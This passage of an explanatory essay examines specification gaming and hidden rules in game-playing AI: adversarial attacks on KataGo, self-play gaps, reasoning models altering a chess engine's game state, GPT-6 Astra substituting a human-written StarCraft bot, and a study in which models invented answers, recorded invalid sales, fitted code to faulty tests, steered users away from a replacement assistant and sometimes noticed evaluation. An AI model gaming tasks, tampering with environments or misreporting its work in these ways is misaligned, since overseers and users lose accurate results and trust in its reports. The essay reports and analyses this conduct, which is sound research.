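The 467% figure for the transformer makes the attack look more compute-intensive than it was. The transformer's training run was short, and most of the compute counted for the adversary had gone into training the original adversary it was built on. The additional training took less compute than training the transformer.

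All three defences made attacks harder, and defending against one known adversary took little compute. But each new adversary found a variation that the program hadn't learned to handle. The rings differed in size, location and the shape of the group inside them, but a person can respond to all of them in the same way. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks did not apply what they had learned about one kind of ring to others.

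### KataGo since 2024

The newest network Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024. They left out the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month because running them would have required changes to their software. KataGo's design has also changed since then, and on 15 September 2026 the project reported on its website that training was going well with new transformer models.

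The 56% and 75% win rates therefore describe a program that is two and a half years old. The change to transformers is a weak reason to expect the problem to be gone, since Tseng and colleagues' own transformer was vulnerable. They also mention a network combining convolutional and transformer layers that handled a set of ring positions better but was still vulnerable. But KataGo's current networks have had much more training than Tseng and colleagues' transformer, and the project may have added more ring positions. Measuring how much harder the current networks are to beat would require training a new adversary against them.

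### Why self-play leaves gaps

In the formal picture, the training distribution was something the designer chose. In self-play, the policy largely determines it, because the program learns from the positions that its own moves produce. Let $d_{\pi}(s)$ be the share of training positions that are position $s$ when policy $\pi$ plays itself. In simplified form, the network learns to predict who wins by reducing

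$$\sum_s d_{\pi}(s)\,\bigl(v(s)-z(s)\bigr)^2,$$

where $v(s)$ is its prediction and $z(s)$ is the average result of the self-play games that went through $s$. A position that never comes up drops out of this sum, just as a missing context does.

Self-play can keep an error in place. Suppose the network wrongly judges rings to be safe. A player using that network won't spend dozens of moves surrounding one, so the games never show that the ring could have been captured. Even if a ring does appear, both players misjudge it in the same way, so neither tries to capture or defend it, and the result may seem to confirm that it was safe.

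Random exploration is unlikely to break this pattern. If capturing a ring took 20 particular moves and the policy chose each one 10% of the time, the whole sequence would occur about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. The real odds are better because many different sequences would work, but a player still has to make a long series of moves that its own network rates as bad. The adversary could learn to do this because it trained against a fixed opponent, KataGo, and any plan that beat KataGo earned a reward, however badly it would do against anyone else.

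Some idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions and a real program plays a limited number of games, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

KataGo's developers already knew that self-play leaves gaps in what the program learns. They start about 14% of its training games from chosen positions that it rarely reaches by itself, including a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. For ladders, a basic tactic in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, they added a hand-written routine that works out the result and gives it to the network. Both fixes required somebody to recognise the weakness first. Wu knew that programs might struggle with rings, but Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence that an opponent could produce them consistently.

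Becoming stronger doesn't necessarily close such gaps. As Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer and, for comparison, a convolutional network, both got better at Go but lost more often to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues noticed that a weak early version of KataGo often survived one of the adversary's earlier attacks, apparently because some of its many unnecessary defensive moves happened to save the threatened group. Stronger players make fewer such moves and so lose this accidental protection, which may help explain why both networks lost more often as they improved.

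The evidence that self-play causes the weakness is still indirect. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play because programs with different networks share the weakness, but they accept that the cause could be deep learning more generally. A lack of rings in training can't be the whole explanation, since KataGo had trained on them for more than a year and still lost to new kinds of ring. A direct test would train a similar network with a method that keeps a varied population of opponents, then attack it in the same way.

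### A game that self-play fails to learn

Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (March 2026) connected these weaknesses in Go with research on Nim, a much simpler game. The underlying preprint, *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022), found that programs trained like AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for Go, chess and shogi, have serious difficulty learning Nim, especially on larger boards.

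In Nim, players take turns removing any number of matchsticks from one heap, and a player who can't move loses. Mathematicians have solved the game completely by writing each heap as a sum of distinct powers of two, so that 3 is 2 + 1 and 5 is 4 + 1. If every power occurs an even number of times across the heaps, the player to move loses against perfect play. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 contain two 4s, one 2 and two 1s. The player to move should take two sticks from the heap of 3, which removes the unpaired 2 and leaves the opponent in a losing position.

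This rule is hard for a network to learn from examples because changing any single heap turns a losing position into a winning one, so positions that look almost the same can have opposite values. Self-play makes this harder, since each position's training label comes from the result of a game between two imperfect players. Their later mistakes can make the label wrong, and Zhou and Riis argue that wrong labels greatly hinder the network from learning the rule.

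Giving the network more information can help. *NIM*, an online demonstration from Queen Mary University of London, compares a network that receives only the current heaps with one that also receives the previous position. The first does little better than chance, but the second can learn to respond to the opponent's last move without working out the rule for the whole board.

With both rings in Go and Nim, the network has to combine information from across the board, and a familiar local pattern can mislead it. But KataGo plays extremely well in nearly every position and fails on a shape that seldom comes up. In Nim the difficult rule applies on every move, so a program that hasn't learned it can go wrong in ordinary games, without an adversary to lead it into an unusual position.

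## Language models and the unwritten rules of chess and StarCraft contests

The match software allowed the adversary that beat KataGo only to place a stone or pass. A language model that plays through a computer has many more options, because it can often also reach the files and programs around the game.

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. To turn one into an agent, researchers connect it to software that runs the commands it writes and sends back the results as text. Since 2024, AI companies have released reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning at length before answering.

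Giving such a model access to a computer changes what the designer has to specify. A chess program rejects illegal moves, but it only checks the moves that players send it. If a model can also run other commands on the same machine, the operating system determines what those commands may do, and it contains no rules about chess. A person asked to win a game of chess assumes this means making better moves than the opponent. In the notation of the formal picture, the intended goal $R$ includes the condition "by playing chess", but the model's instruction, which takes the place of $\tilde{R}$, may not.

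Language models also arrive at exploits differently. The CoastRunners boat circled its lagoon because training had repeatedly rewarded circling. A language model in a contest has usually finished its training and may never have practised that contest, so it acts on its reading of the task. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, call exploits that arise this way "deployment-time specification gaming". Explaining them requires looking at both the wording of the task and what earlier training made the model likely to do.

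### Chess against an engine the models could not beat

In February 2025, Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published a chess experiment in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), each model faced a losing position against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, and had access to the game environment's files. The reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, altered the state of the game in a substantial share of trials without any hint. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried similar workarounds only after the researchers told them that normal play would not succeed.

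How badly this reflects on the models depends partly on how one reads the task. If a model is told to win and can't find legal moves that win, changing the game is the only way left to follow the instruction literally. On this reading, the wording encouraged the behaviour, and the experiment mostly measured how literally each model takes an instruction. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* draws a related distinction between the chess design, in which the model must choose between honesty and success, and its own experiment, which doesn't force that choice.

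However, ordinary instructions often leave out conditions. Someone who asks an assistant to win a game, or to make a program pass its tests, doesn't list every forbidden shortcut, so a useful assistant has to infer the obvious ones. Real tasks are also sometimes impossible, and then the assistant should fail and report it.

The results give some support to both views. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't tamper with the game until they got the hint, so the original wording didn't lead every model to tamper. But the hint only changed the wording, and that was enough to make those two models do it. They may also have been less able to find a workaround unaided, in which case their earlier restraint is little evidence of how they understood the task.

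A cleaner test would change only the instruction, asking the same model in some trials to win and in others to win using only legal moves. If the model altered the game only under the first instruction, the wording would explain most of its behavior. No interpretation of the task could excuse altering the game after being told to use only legal moves.

### GPT-6 Astra and the human-written bot

In StarSkirmish, a contest that Kai McPheeters runs, each language model writes a bot to play StarCraft: Brood War, the 1998 expansion of StarCraft. The bot then plays without further help.

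In the benchmark version described in *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), a model has one hour to write a C++ bot that plays as the Protoss. During that hour it can compile its code, play practice games against bots of different strengths and read summaries of those games. The strongest practice opponent is Stardust, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020. In the tournament that follows, 50 bots from ten models, nine competitive human-written bots and three simple demonstration bots all play one another six times.

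A model's score depends on its win rate, rescaled so that Stardust gets 100 and the weakest demonstration bot gets 0. A model that handed in Stardust as its own work would therefore score about 100, the same as a model that had written an equally good bot.

On 2 October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra faced Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a human-written bot called Pluto in a live StarSkirmish contest. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft* (Kotzer, 2026) gives the fullest account. Astra was struggling, and it downloaded the bot Stardust and swapped it in for its own. McPheeters posted on X, "I am rolling back GPT-6 Astra's code so its not contaminated". Astra then continued in the contest.

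#### Did this break a rule?

According to the benchmark description, the task is to write a bot, and the purpose is to measure how strong a bot each model can write. Kicevski (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*, puts it more bluntly: "The task was to build a bot, not import a finished one." That is a sensible reading of "write", but Kicevski isn't quoting the rules, and Kotzer doesn't quote a rule against existing code either.

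The swap can be called specification gaming even without such a rule. Stardust's results don't measure how well Astra can write a bot, and McPheeters' rollback shows that the organiser didn't intend the swap. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) describes a debate over whether Astra was cheating or solving a problem. It could have been doing both, since downloading the best available bot is a good way to win matches but doesn't accomplish the task of writing one.

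None of the three tools in the benchmark description is for downloading files, so Astra presumably had wider access to the computer in the live contest. If so, blocking downloads might have prevented the swap without changing the wording of the task.

#### What the reports disagree about

Reports differ on how far the swap went. Like Kotzer, Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026) reports that Astra ran Stardust as its own bot. Kicevski writes that Astra "tried" to use it. Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) describes a download and an attempt to cheat that McPheeters stopped. IBTimes UK calls the swap "alleged".

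These reports are not independent. Kicevski relies on Kotzer's article, and four of the five cite the same post by McPheeters. That post is the best evidence, and the word "contaminated" suggests that code from Stardust at least got into Astra's bot. It doesn't show whether Stardust played a match that counted.

Kotzer reports that, a few hours after the rollback, McPheeters said Astra could now beat top-tier bots. Europa Press reported on 5 October that Astra had beaten the high-level bots and had only Pluto left, in a match that was still unfinished. The same article states that no AI has ever beaten a human-written bot at Brood War, which seems to contradict those wins. Neither article gives the number of games.

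Later results suggest caution. On 15 October, McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, ranked GPT-6 Astra first among the language models, but its bots won only 7% of their games against Stardust and two other leading human-written bots, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. Astra had written these bots afresh in one-hour runs, so the figure doesn't measure the restored bot from 2 October, which may have had more time. It does show how little a few wins would mean. A bot that wins 7% of its games against an opponent has a chance of

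$$1-0.93^{6}\approx 35\%$$

of winning at least one game out of six.

The rollback may also not have removed everything Astra gained from the download. If the model had read Stardust's code, the text could have stayed in its working record after McPheeters restored the files, and the model could have used it to improve the restored bot. McPheeters' post mentions only the code.

#### Was the model frustrated?

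The claim that Astra was frustrated comes from an onlooker, Rod Breslau, who posted that it "kept losing, got frustrated, and then cheated". Kotzer's headline repeated the idea, and the headline in Spider's Web called the behaviour very human. Viewers saw a run of poor results followed by a download. Kotzer quotes nothing from Astra's reasoning that suggests an emotion.

Astra's losses were evidence that its bot was too weak, and a stronger bot, Stardust, was available, which could explain the download. To find out whether losing triggered it, McPheeters could rerun the contest many times, sometimes against weak opponents and sometimes against strong ones. If Astra downloaded Stardust equally often when it was winning, the losses would not be the cause. Results from a single afternoon aren't enough to establish this or how often Astra would do the same thing again.

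### Eight settings, none of them a game

To measure how common such behaviour is, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight non-game settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. They regard the Palisade chess experiment and a similar one with tic-tac-toe as toy settings, and they wanted something closer to ordinary work.

| Setting | Situation | What counts as gaming |
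|---|---|---|
| Customer service | The model should give every customer a link for rating its performance | Withholding the link more often from an angry customer than from a friendly one |
| Data entry | The file describing one of the tasks is empty, and the check on the answers is loose | Inventing an answer without reporting the problem |
| Email assistant | An email recommends a replacement for the assistant | Telling the user to ignore it more often than a similar email about another product |
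| Sales | The valid sales are too few to meet the quota | Reaching the quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy problems | One of the tests expects a wrong result | Submitting code that passes every test |
| Coding, hard problems | As above | As above |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | The model learns that one wrong answer will get the most points | Choosing that answer |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | A harmful or otherwise undesirable action earns a high reward | Choosing that action |

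For customer service and email, the rate is the difference between two conditions. For example, if a model withholds the link from 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones, its rate is 20%. Subtracting keeps forgetfulness from counting as gaming. In the other settings, the rate is the share of trials in which the model takes the unintended action.

Every leading model in the study gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often on average, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. Average rates were highest in the easy coding problems, the multiple-choice questions with a revealed score, and the sales setting, though the order varied between models. The leading models came out in 2025, so the ranking doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

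The dispute over wording applies to some of these settings too. When a prompt tells the model which answer will get the most points, the model could reasonably read that as a request to choose that answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that their tasks may contain ambiguities they missed, but point out that in most settings at least one model had a low gaming rate, so the tasks don't mislead every model into gaming them. That is a fair answer for a setting as a whole, but a model with a high rate may still have understood the task differently from a model with a low one.

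Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested. In the email setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro once wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Such remarks were extremely rare, but the researchers could read only part of most models' reasoning, and a model can adjust its behaviour to a test without mentioning it.

### What reinforcement learning adds

The chess experiment compared models from different companies, which differed in much more than whether they were reasoning models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made a closer comparison, using four pairs of models in which developers had made the second by training the first further. In three pairs, reinforcement learning had turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. One of these pairs was DeepSeek V3 and R1, and R1 was among the models that altered the chess game.

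In all four pairs, the second model gamed its specifications more often. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170%, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13% and 27%. The rate rose by 56% from DeepSeek V3 to R1. The smallest increase came from the fourth pair, two versions of OLMo 3. This fits the explanation, because the first OLMo model was already partly a reasoning model, having learned to imitate reasoning written by R1 and other reasoning models.

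Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 43% in the five settings without coding and by 301%, to about four times its earlier level, in data entry and the two coding settings. Developers had trained all of these models on mathematics and coding problems, so the effect was largest on tasks that resembled the training.

This supports a role for reinforcement learning much better than the chess comparison does, but it doesn't show how reinforcement learning contributes. The models may have found exploits during training and earned reward for them, as MA-Trace's StarCraft II agents did when they learned to keep their enemies alive, and later used similar tricks elsewhere. Training could also have taught the models a general style of reasoning for spotting such opportunities. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations for the leading models because they could not see the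 training tasks or what the models did on them.

Part of the rise may reflect greater ability. The models without the extra training sometimes made too little progress on the data-entry task to be able to game it. A low rate of gaming in a weak model can mean that the model never reached the loophole, as with the NetHack check that counted a hallucination as the Oracle.

### More time to think

Developers can also let a trained model reason for longer. This could reduce gaming if exploits are hasty answers that the model would drop on reflection, or increase it if finding an exploit takes thought. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared reasoning budgets of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the built-in low and high settings for OpenAI's models and Gemini 3 Pro.

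All six models had a higher average rate with more reasoning. If the reasoning budget made no difference, all six would rise by chance only about once in 64 times, although the models faced the same tasks and so aren't fully independent tests. The error bars overlapped for three of the six. OpenAI's models showed the strongest effect.

Results varied a good deal from the averages, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. In the sales task, for example, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales with a larger reasoning budget, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The two Claude models also had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning. Both ideas therefore probably hold in some cases, and a larger budget doesn't reliably make a model behave better or worse.

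### Prohibitions and a way to give up

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then changed the prompts, which is the kind of test needed in the chess dispute. One version gave the model a way to give up in data entry and the two coding settings, where the task as given has no proper solution. The prompt told the model to skip any data-entry task it couldn't solve or, in the coding settings, to enter a command that ended the attempt without submitting anything.

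The option to give up almost solved the problem in data entry, where the rate of gaming fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. It worked less well in coding. Across all three settings, it greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models but left the rate for the others unchanged or slightly higher.

These results are the closest available evidence on how models would respond if a chess prompt allowed them to accept defeat, because a game the model can't win also has no proper solution. They suggest that some models would take the offer and others would not. Measuring how much the offer helps would require a test on chess itself, since the same offer had such different effects on whether models invented a summary and whether they passed a faulty test.

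In the other version, the researchers prohibited the specific exploit in each of the eight settings. For example, they told the model not to write code that only recognised the test cases, or not to choose who received the rating link based on how the conversation had gone. Gaming decreased in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Invalid sales fell almost to zero, which suggests that the models could recognise an invalid sale and that the original prompt had allowed them to record one anyway.

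The coding settings again improved much less. A model could make up to three attempts, and after each one it saw the result that every test expected, including the wrong result expected by the faulty test. That feedback may have led models to keep fitting their code to the faulty test even after the prohibition, though the study doesn't test this explanation. Some models still gamed a task after the prompt had ruled out the exploit, and a gap in the wording can't explain those cases.

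Designers seldom know exactly what to forbid, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did because they had built the loopholes themselves. They expect prompts with such prohibitions to work less well in real use. StarSkirmish could now add a rule against submitting other people's bots. A more general instruction, such as asking for original code that relies only on the tools provided, would cover more cases, but each model would have to work out what it excludes.

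## Language-model players: rules they have read and rules they must discover

An agent that learns only by playing NetHack has to play during a full moon to learn its effects, whereas a language model has probably read about them on a wiki. Players have documented NetHack for decades, so language models should do well at it if wide reading were enough to close the gap between training and use. Reading helps much less in a new game that nobody has written about, because the model has to work out the rules as it plays.

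### Stating a rule and acting on it

An early test was NetPlay, a NetHack agent that Dominik Jeurissen and colleagues described in 2024. It used GPT-4 to choose among ready-made skills and needed no training on the game. It did well with detailed instructions but struggled when the task was vague.

Later that year, *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six game environments, including NetHack. Cupiał and Wołczyk, who had discovered the full-moon problem, both worked on it. An opening prompt explains the rules and lists the actions. The model then receives a text description of the situation, with a character map in NetHack, and replies with its next action. It can see its last 16 observations. Because NetHack's score is a poor guide to progress, *BALROG* introduced its own measure, which runs from 0 to 100%.

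The best model on NetHack, o1-preview, averaged 1.5%. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described rotten food as very dangerous when asked. Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap".

It is less clear why GPT-4o didn't use its knowledge while playing. In a question about rotten food, the food is already described as rotten, whereas a player has to realise that a particular corpse is too old to eat. NetHack doesn't display a corpse's age, and the fight that produced it may have happened more than 16 observations ago. GPT-4o may therefore have failed to recognise that the rule applied. Adding each corpse's age to the observations would test this. If the model still ate old corpses, poor memory couldn't be the explanation.

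### How far language models get in NetHack

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, published in September 2026, gives the fullest recent figures, though GPT-5, the strongest model in its results, dates from 2025. GPT-5 played 32 games by choosing among coded skills and another 32 by choosing single basic actions.

| GPT-5's average result | Coded skills | Basic actions |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | 4.64% | 1.78% |
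| Score | 1,279 | 233 |
| Dungeon level | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Games that reached level 4 | 84% | 3% |
| Games that reached level 8 | 25% | 0% |
| Cost per game | $6.44 | $50.41 |

GPT-5 had read the same material about NetHack in both conditions, but it scored more than five times as many points with skills. Much of its trouble with basic actions therefore came from having to carry out a plan one step at a time, not from ignorance of the game. Even with skills, it got less than a twentieth of the way through the game by this measure.

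Newer models can do better. In the game where a prayer saved the hero, Claude Opus 5.5 scored nearly five times the median score of the program that won the 2021 competition, though still far less than people score when they win. That was a single game, so it doesn't show how well the model usually plays.

Better memory also helps. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gives a model a complete log of its play, which it can search by writing code. The same basic agent did better on NetHack with the log than without it.

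### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose co-founder François Chollet designed the benchmark (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The Foundation hired developers to invent games unlike any existing ones, so that remembering other games would help little.

Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo the last move, or click on a cell. The screen doesn't show what the keys do or how to win. The standard prompt for language models contains little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

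The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys. They rely only on ideas the designers expect everyone to have, for example that objects persist and can collide. An easy first level introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine them with new ones. Nothing changes while the player is thinking, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

The public can play 25 of the games. The Foundation uses another 55 to test companies' models and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practising on the public ones is less useful.

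At the launch on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the leading AI systems. The human score means that people can solve every game, though not everyone who tries one succeeds. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation accepted it only if at least two of them completed every level.

### The bucket in cd82

The public game cd82 shows what discovering the rules involves. The player controls a container, and a small picture in the top-left corner shows a pattern. To solve the game, a player has to:

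1. find the key that rotates the container;
2. find the key that dips it in paint;
3. realise that the picture in the corner is the target;
4. turn the container so that dipping it reproduces the target.

The first two steps only require pressing keys and watching what changes. The third is harder because nothing identifies the picture as a goal, and the fourth combines everything learned so far.

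ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models failed at the game. Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed the rotation by its fourth action and the paint by its sixth, but it never connected them with the target and scored 0%. GPT-5.5 treated the game as a falling-sand simulation or as Flood-It, a puzzle in which the player fills a board with one colour.

By July 2026, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of the game cd82. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels after a change to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed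 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), two changes by OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. The model could therefore already work out more of the rules than its official score suggested, but it kept losing its conclusions.

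### What a wasted action costs

The benchmark measures how many actions a player needs, not just how many levels the player completes. Let $a_l$ be the number of actions an agent takes to complete level $l$, and $h_l$ the median number among the people who completed it. The level score is

$$S_l=\min\!\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^{2}.$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human median gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Exploratory actions count as much as those that carry out the solution, so trying every possibility lowers the score even when it works.

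The limit of 1.15 guards against exploits. If people need 20 actions and an agent finds a bug that completes the level in 2, the ratio would be 10, and that one level could dominate the score for the whole game. (The paper's text puts the highest level score at 115%, but the formula squares the limit, which gives 132%.)

Later levels count for more. In a game with $L$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the game score is

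$$E=\min\!\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l}\right).$$

The weights for cd82's six levels add up to 21. An agent that completes only the first level, as fast as the median person, scores $1/21$, or 4.8%. One that completes the first three at that pace scores $6/21$, or 28.6%, which is more than the 25% for an agent that solves the whole game with twice as many actions as people need. A low score can therefore mean that an agent never understood the game, or that it did but used many actions.

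To save money, the Foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible because such a level would earn at most 4%. That is true of the level itself, but the cutoff also prevents the agent from playing later levels, which it might have played well after a slow start on the first.

Reasoning and running code do not count as actions, so an agent can plan each move for as long as it likes. This favours models, which can do far more calculation between moves than a volunteer in a 90-minute session. However, the human median excludes everyone who gave up on the level, which makes it a harder standard for models to match.

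### From under 1% to 100%

Scores stayed very low for the first few months and then rose quickly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the July score, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results the Foundation released on 4 December.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness with the company's own memory features |
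|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | none reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | none reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | none reported |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. With that harness, GPT-6 Astra beat the human median on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. Before the launch, the Foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even once AI could solve the games.

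GPT-6 Astra's scores depended more on memory than on how long it reasoned. In the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning setting. When it could keep its earlier reasoning, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning.

Replays of the maze game tu93 show how GPT-6 Astra handled unknown rules. Using a harness that let it run code, the model wrote a program to find its way through the maze, added rules for combat and then for moving guards, and checked the program's predictions against what happened. Zeng and colleagues built their harness, Schema, around the same idea. The model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program on everything it has seen so far, and uses the program to plan its moves. If a prediction fails, the model revises the program.

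Schema reached 99% on the public games in July, using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. *Schema* (2026), the later paper, counts 183 levels in those games. The 99% is not comparable with the scores in the table because the public games are easier than the private ones, and because Zeng and colleagues used a second model to rerun any game on which Schema scored below 80 and kept the higher score.

Part of the early difficulty may have had nothing to do with hidden rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) replaced the grids in five of the public games with short strings of text. People needed far fewer steps than the models in the original games, but not in the text versions. This suggests that reading the grid was a large part of the problem, though some of the puzzles are spatial and changed when they were converted to text.

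The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues instead that models could see the games well enough. It cites a variant of one game in which a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. But the harness might have helped the model read the grid as well as choose a strategy, so this result doesn't settle the question. In another game, the same harness left the score at 0%, which suggests that advice based on a few games doesn't necessarily apply to others.

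### Tea for a thirsty guard

Some of the early failures came from models mistaking a new game for a familiar one. In the 160 replays that ARC Prize examined, models repeatedly explained new mechanics in terms of Tetris, Frogger, Pong and other games. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combining keys, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks.

These comparisons might be more a result of failure than a cause, since a model that hasn't figured out how a game works may mention familiar games because it has no better explanation. GPT-5.5's explanations also came from separate runs that encouraged it to describe its thinking, not from the runs that produced its official score.

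A playthrough of Pokémon Blue by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gives clearer evidence. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, streamed the run in 2025, and Google described it in its technical report on the model. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and hands it over, but in the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants tea instead.

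Gemini spent many hours in Pokémon Blue looking for tea, an item that isn't in the game. The rule it had learned was correct for a different version of the game. An agent with no knowledge of Pokémon might also have been stuck at the guard, but it would have had no reason to look for tea.

Gemini finished the game despite this. For a second run, Zhang told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. Google's report says the instruction seemed to help at least partly. The second run took about half as long, though other parts of the setup had also changed.

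OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed. This shows progress in playing a long game, but it can't show whether the newer model would avoid Gemini's mistake, because the guard in FireRed does want tea.

Models can also be misled by a wrong rule they inferred earlier in the same game. In the ARC-AGI-3 game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while assuming that a click teleported its character. The real mechanic involved pushing objects and matching shapes, but the first level could be completed with the wrong theory. On the second level, Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

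### Are hidden rules a passing problem?

In less than nine months, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come with no instructions, rose from 0.5% to 100%. The largest gains came with general abilities and better memory. One could conclude that hidden rules will soon stop mattering, since a model that can work out an invented game faster than most people should also cope with a few unfamiliar rules in NetHack.

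But ARC-AGI-3 is a favourable setting for learning during play. Its games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one careful test can establish a rule. In NetHack, chance affects most outcomes, so a player would need hundreds of blows to detect the effect of one extra point of Luck. Mistakes are also more serious in NetHack. An ARC-AGI-3 player usually loses only some actions, while a NetHack player who discovers that prayer fails on Friday the 13th will probably lose the hero soon afterwards.

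The models may also have had relevant practice. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that developers could train on large numbers of similar games, and reports a sign of such training on the Foundation's earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 matched the numbers in a puzzle to the correct colours, although the prompt didn't include the mapping. This doesn't show that any company trained on imitations of ARC-AGI-3, but a model that scores highly on new games may still have practised the format.

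Fewer observations support the opposite view, that remembered rules mislead a model when a game's version differs. The tea example is a single episode with a 2025 model. The models that mistook ls20 and cd82 for other games scored below 1% overall. Their successors solve nearly everything, and a stronger model may drop a wrong rule sooner.

However, the success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't answer this objection, because a player who receives no instructions knows that the rules are missing and has good reason to experiment. Gemini had no such reason because it already had an answer. A model that had read older NetHack guides could fail in the same way in NetHack 5.0 by relying on a lizard corpse, which no longer protects the hero at new moon.

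A direct test would change a few rules of a well-documented game. The same model would play the original game, the altered game without any warning, and the altered game with a warning that some rules had changed. If it did badly only without the warning, the problem would be its reliance on the rules it had read. If it did equally badly with the warning, the problem would be its inability to find the new rules even when told that some had changed.

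## What has been tried to prevent these failures

Researchers can fix a hidden condition, such as NetHack's date or random seed, before every test. This makes the results repeatable, but the agent gets no practice under other conditions.

### What happens when nothing varies

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment, the software many researchers use to run its games, originally added none. Every game started in the same state, and the same actions always had the same results. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorising a sequence of joystick movements and ignoring the screen.

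Machado and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested a program called the Brute, which stores every sequence of play it has tried, repeats the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move in search of something better. Because the game responds the same way every time, one try is enough to learn where a move leads. In an earlier test, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

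Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At each time step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The agent can choose again at the next step, so delays are usually short, and only about one new action in 64 is delayed by three steps or more. They compared the Brute's scores with those of DQN, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

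| Game | Brute, ordinary | Brute, sticky | DQN, ordinary | DQN, sticky |
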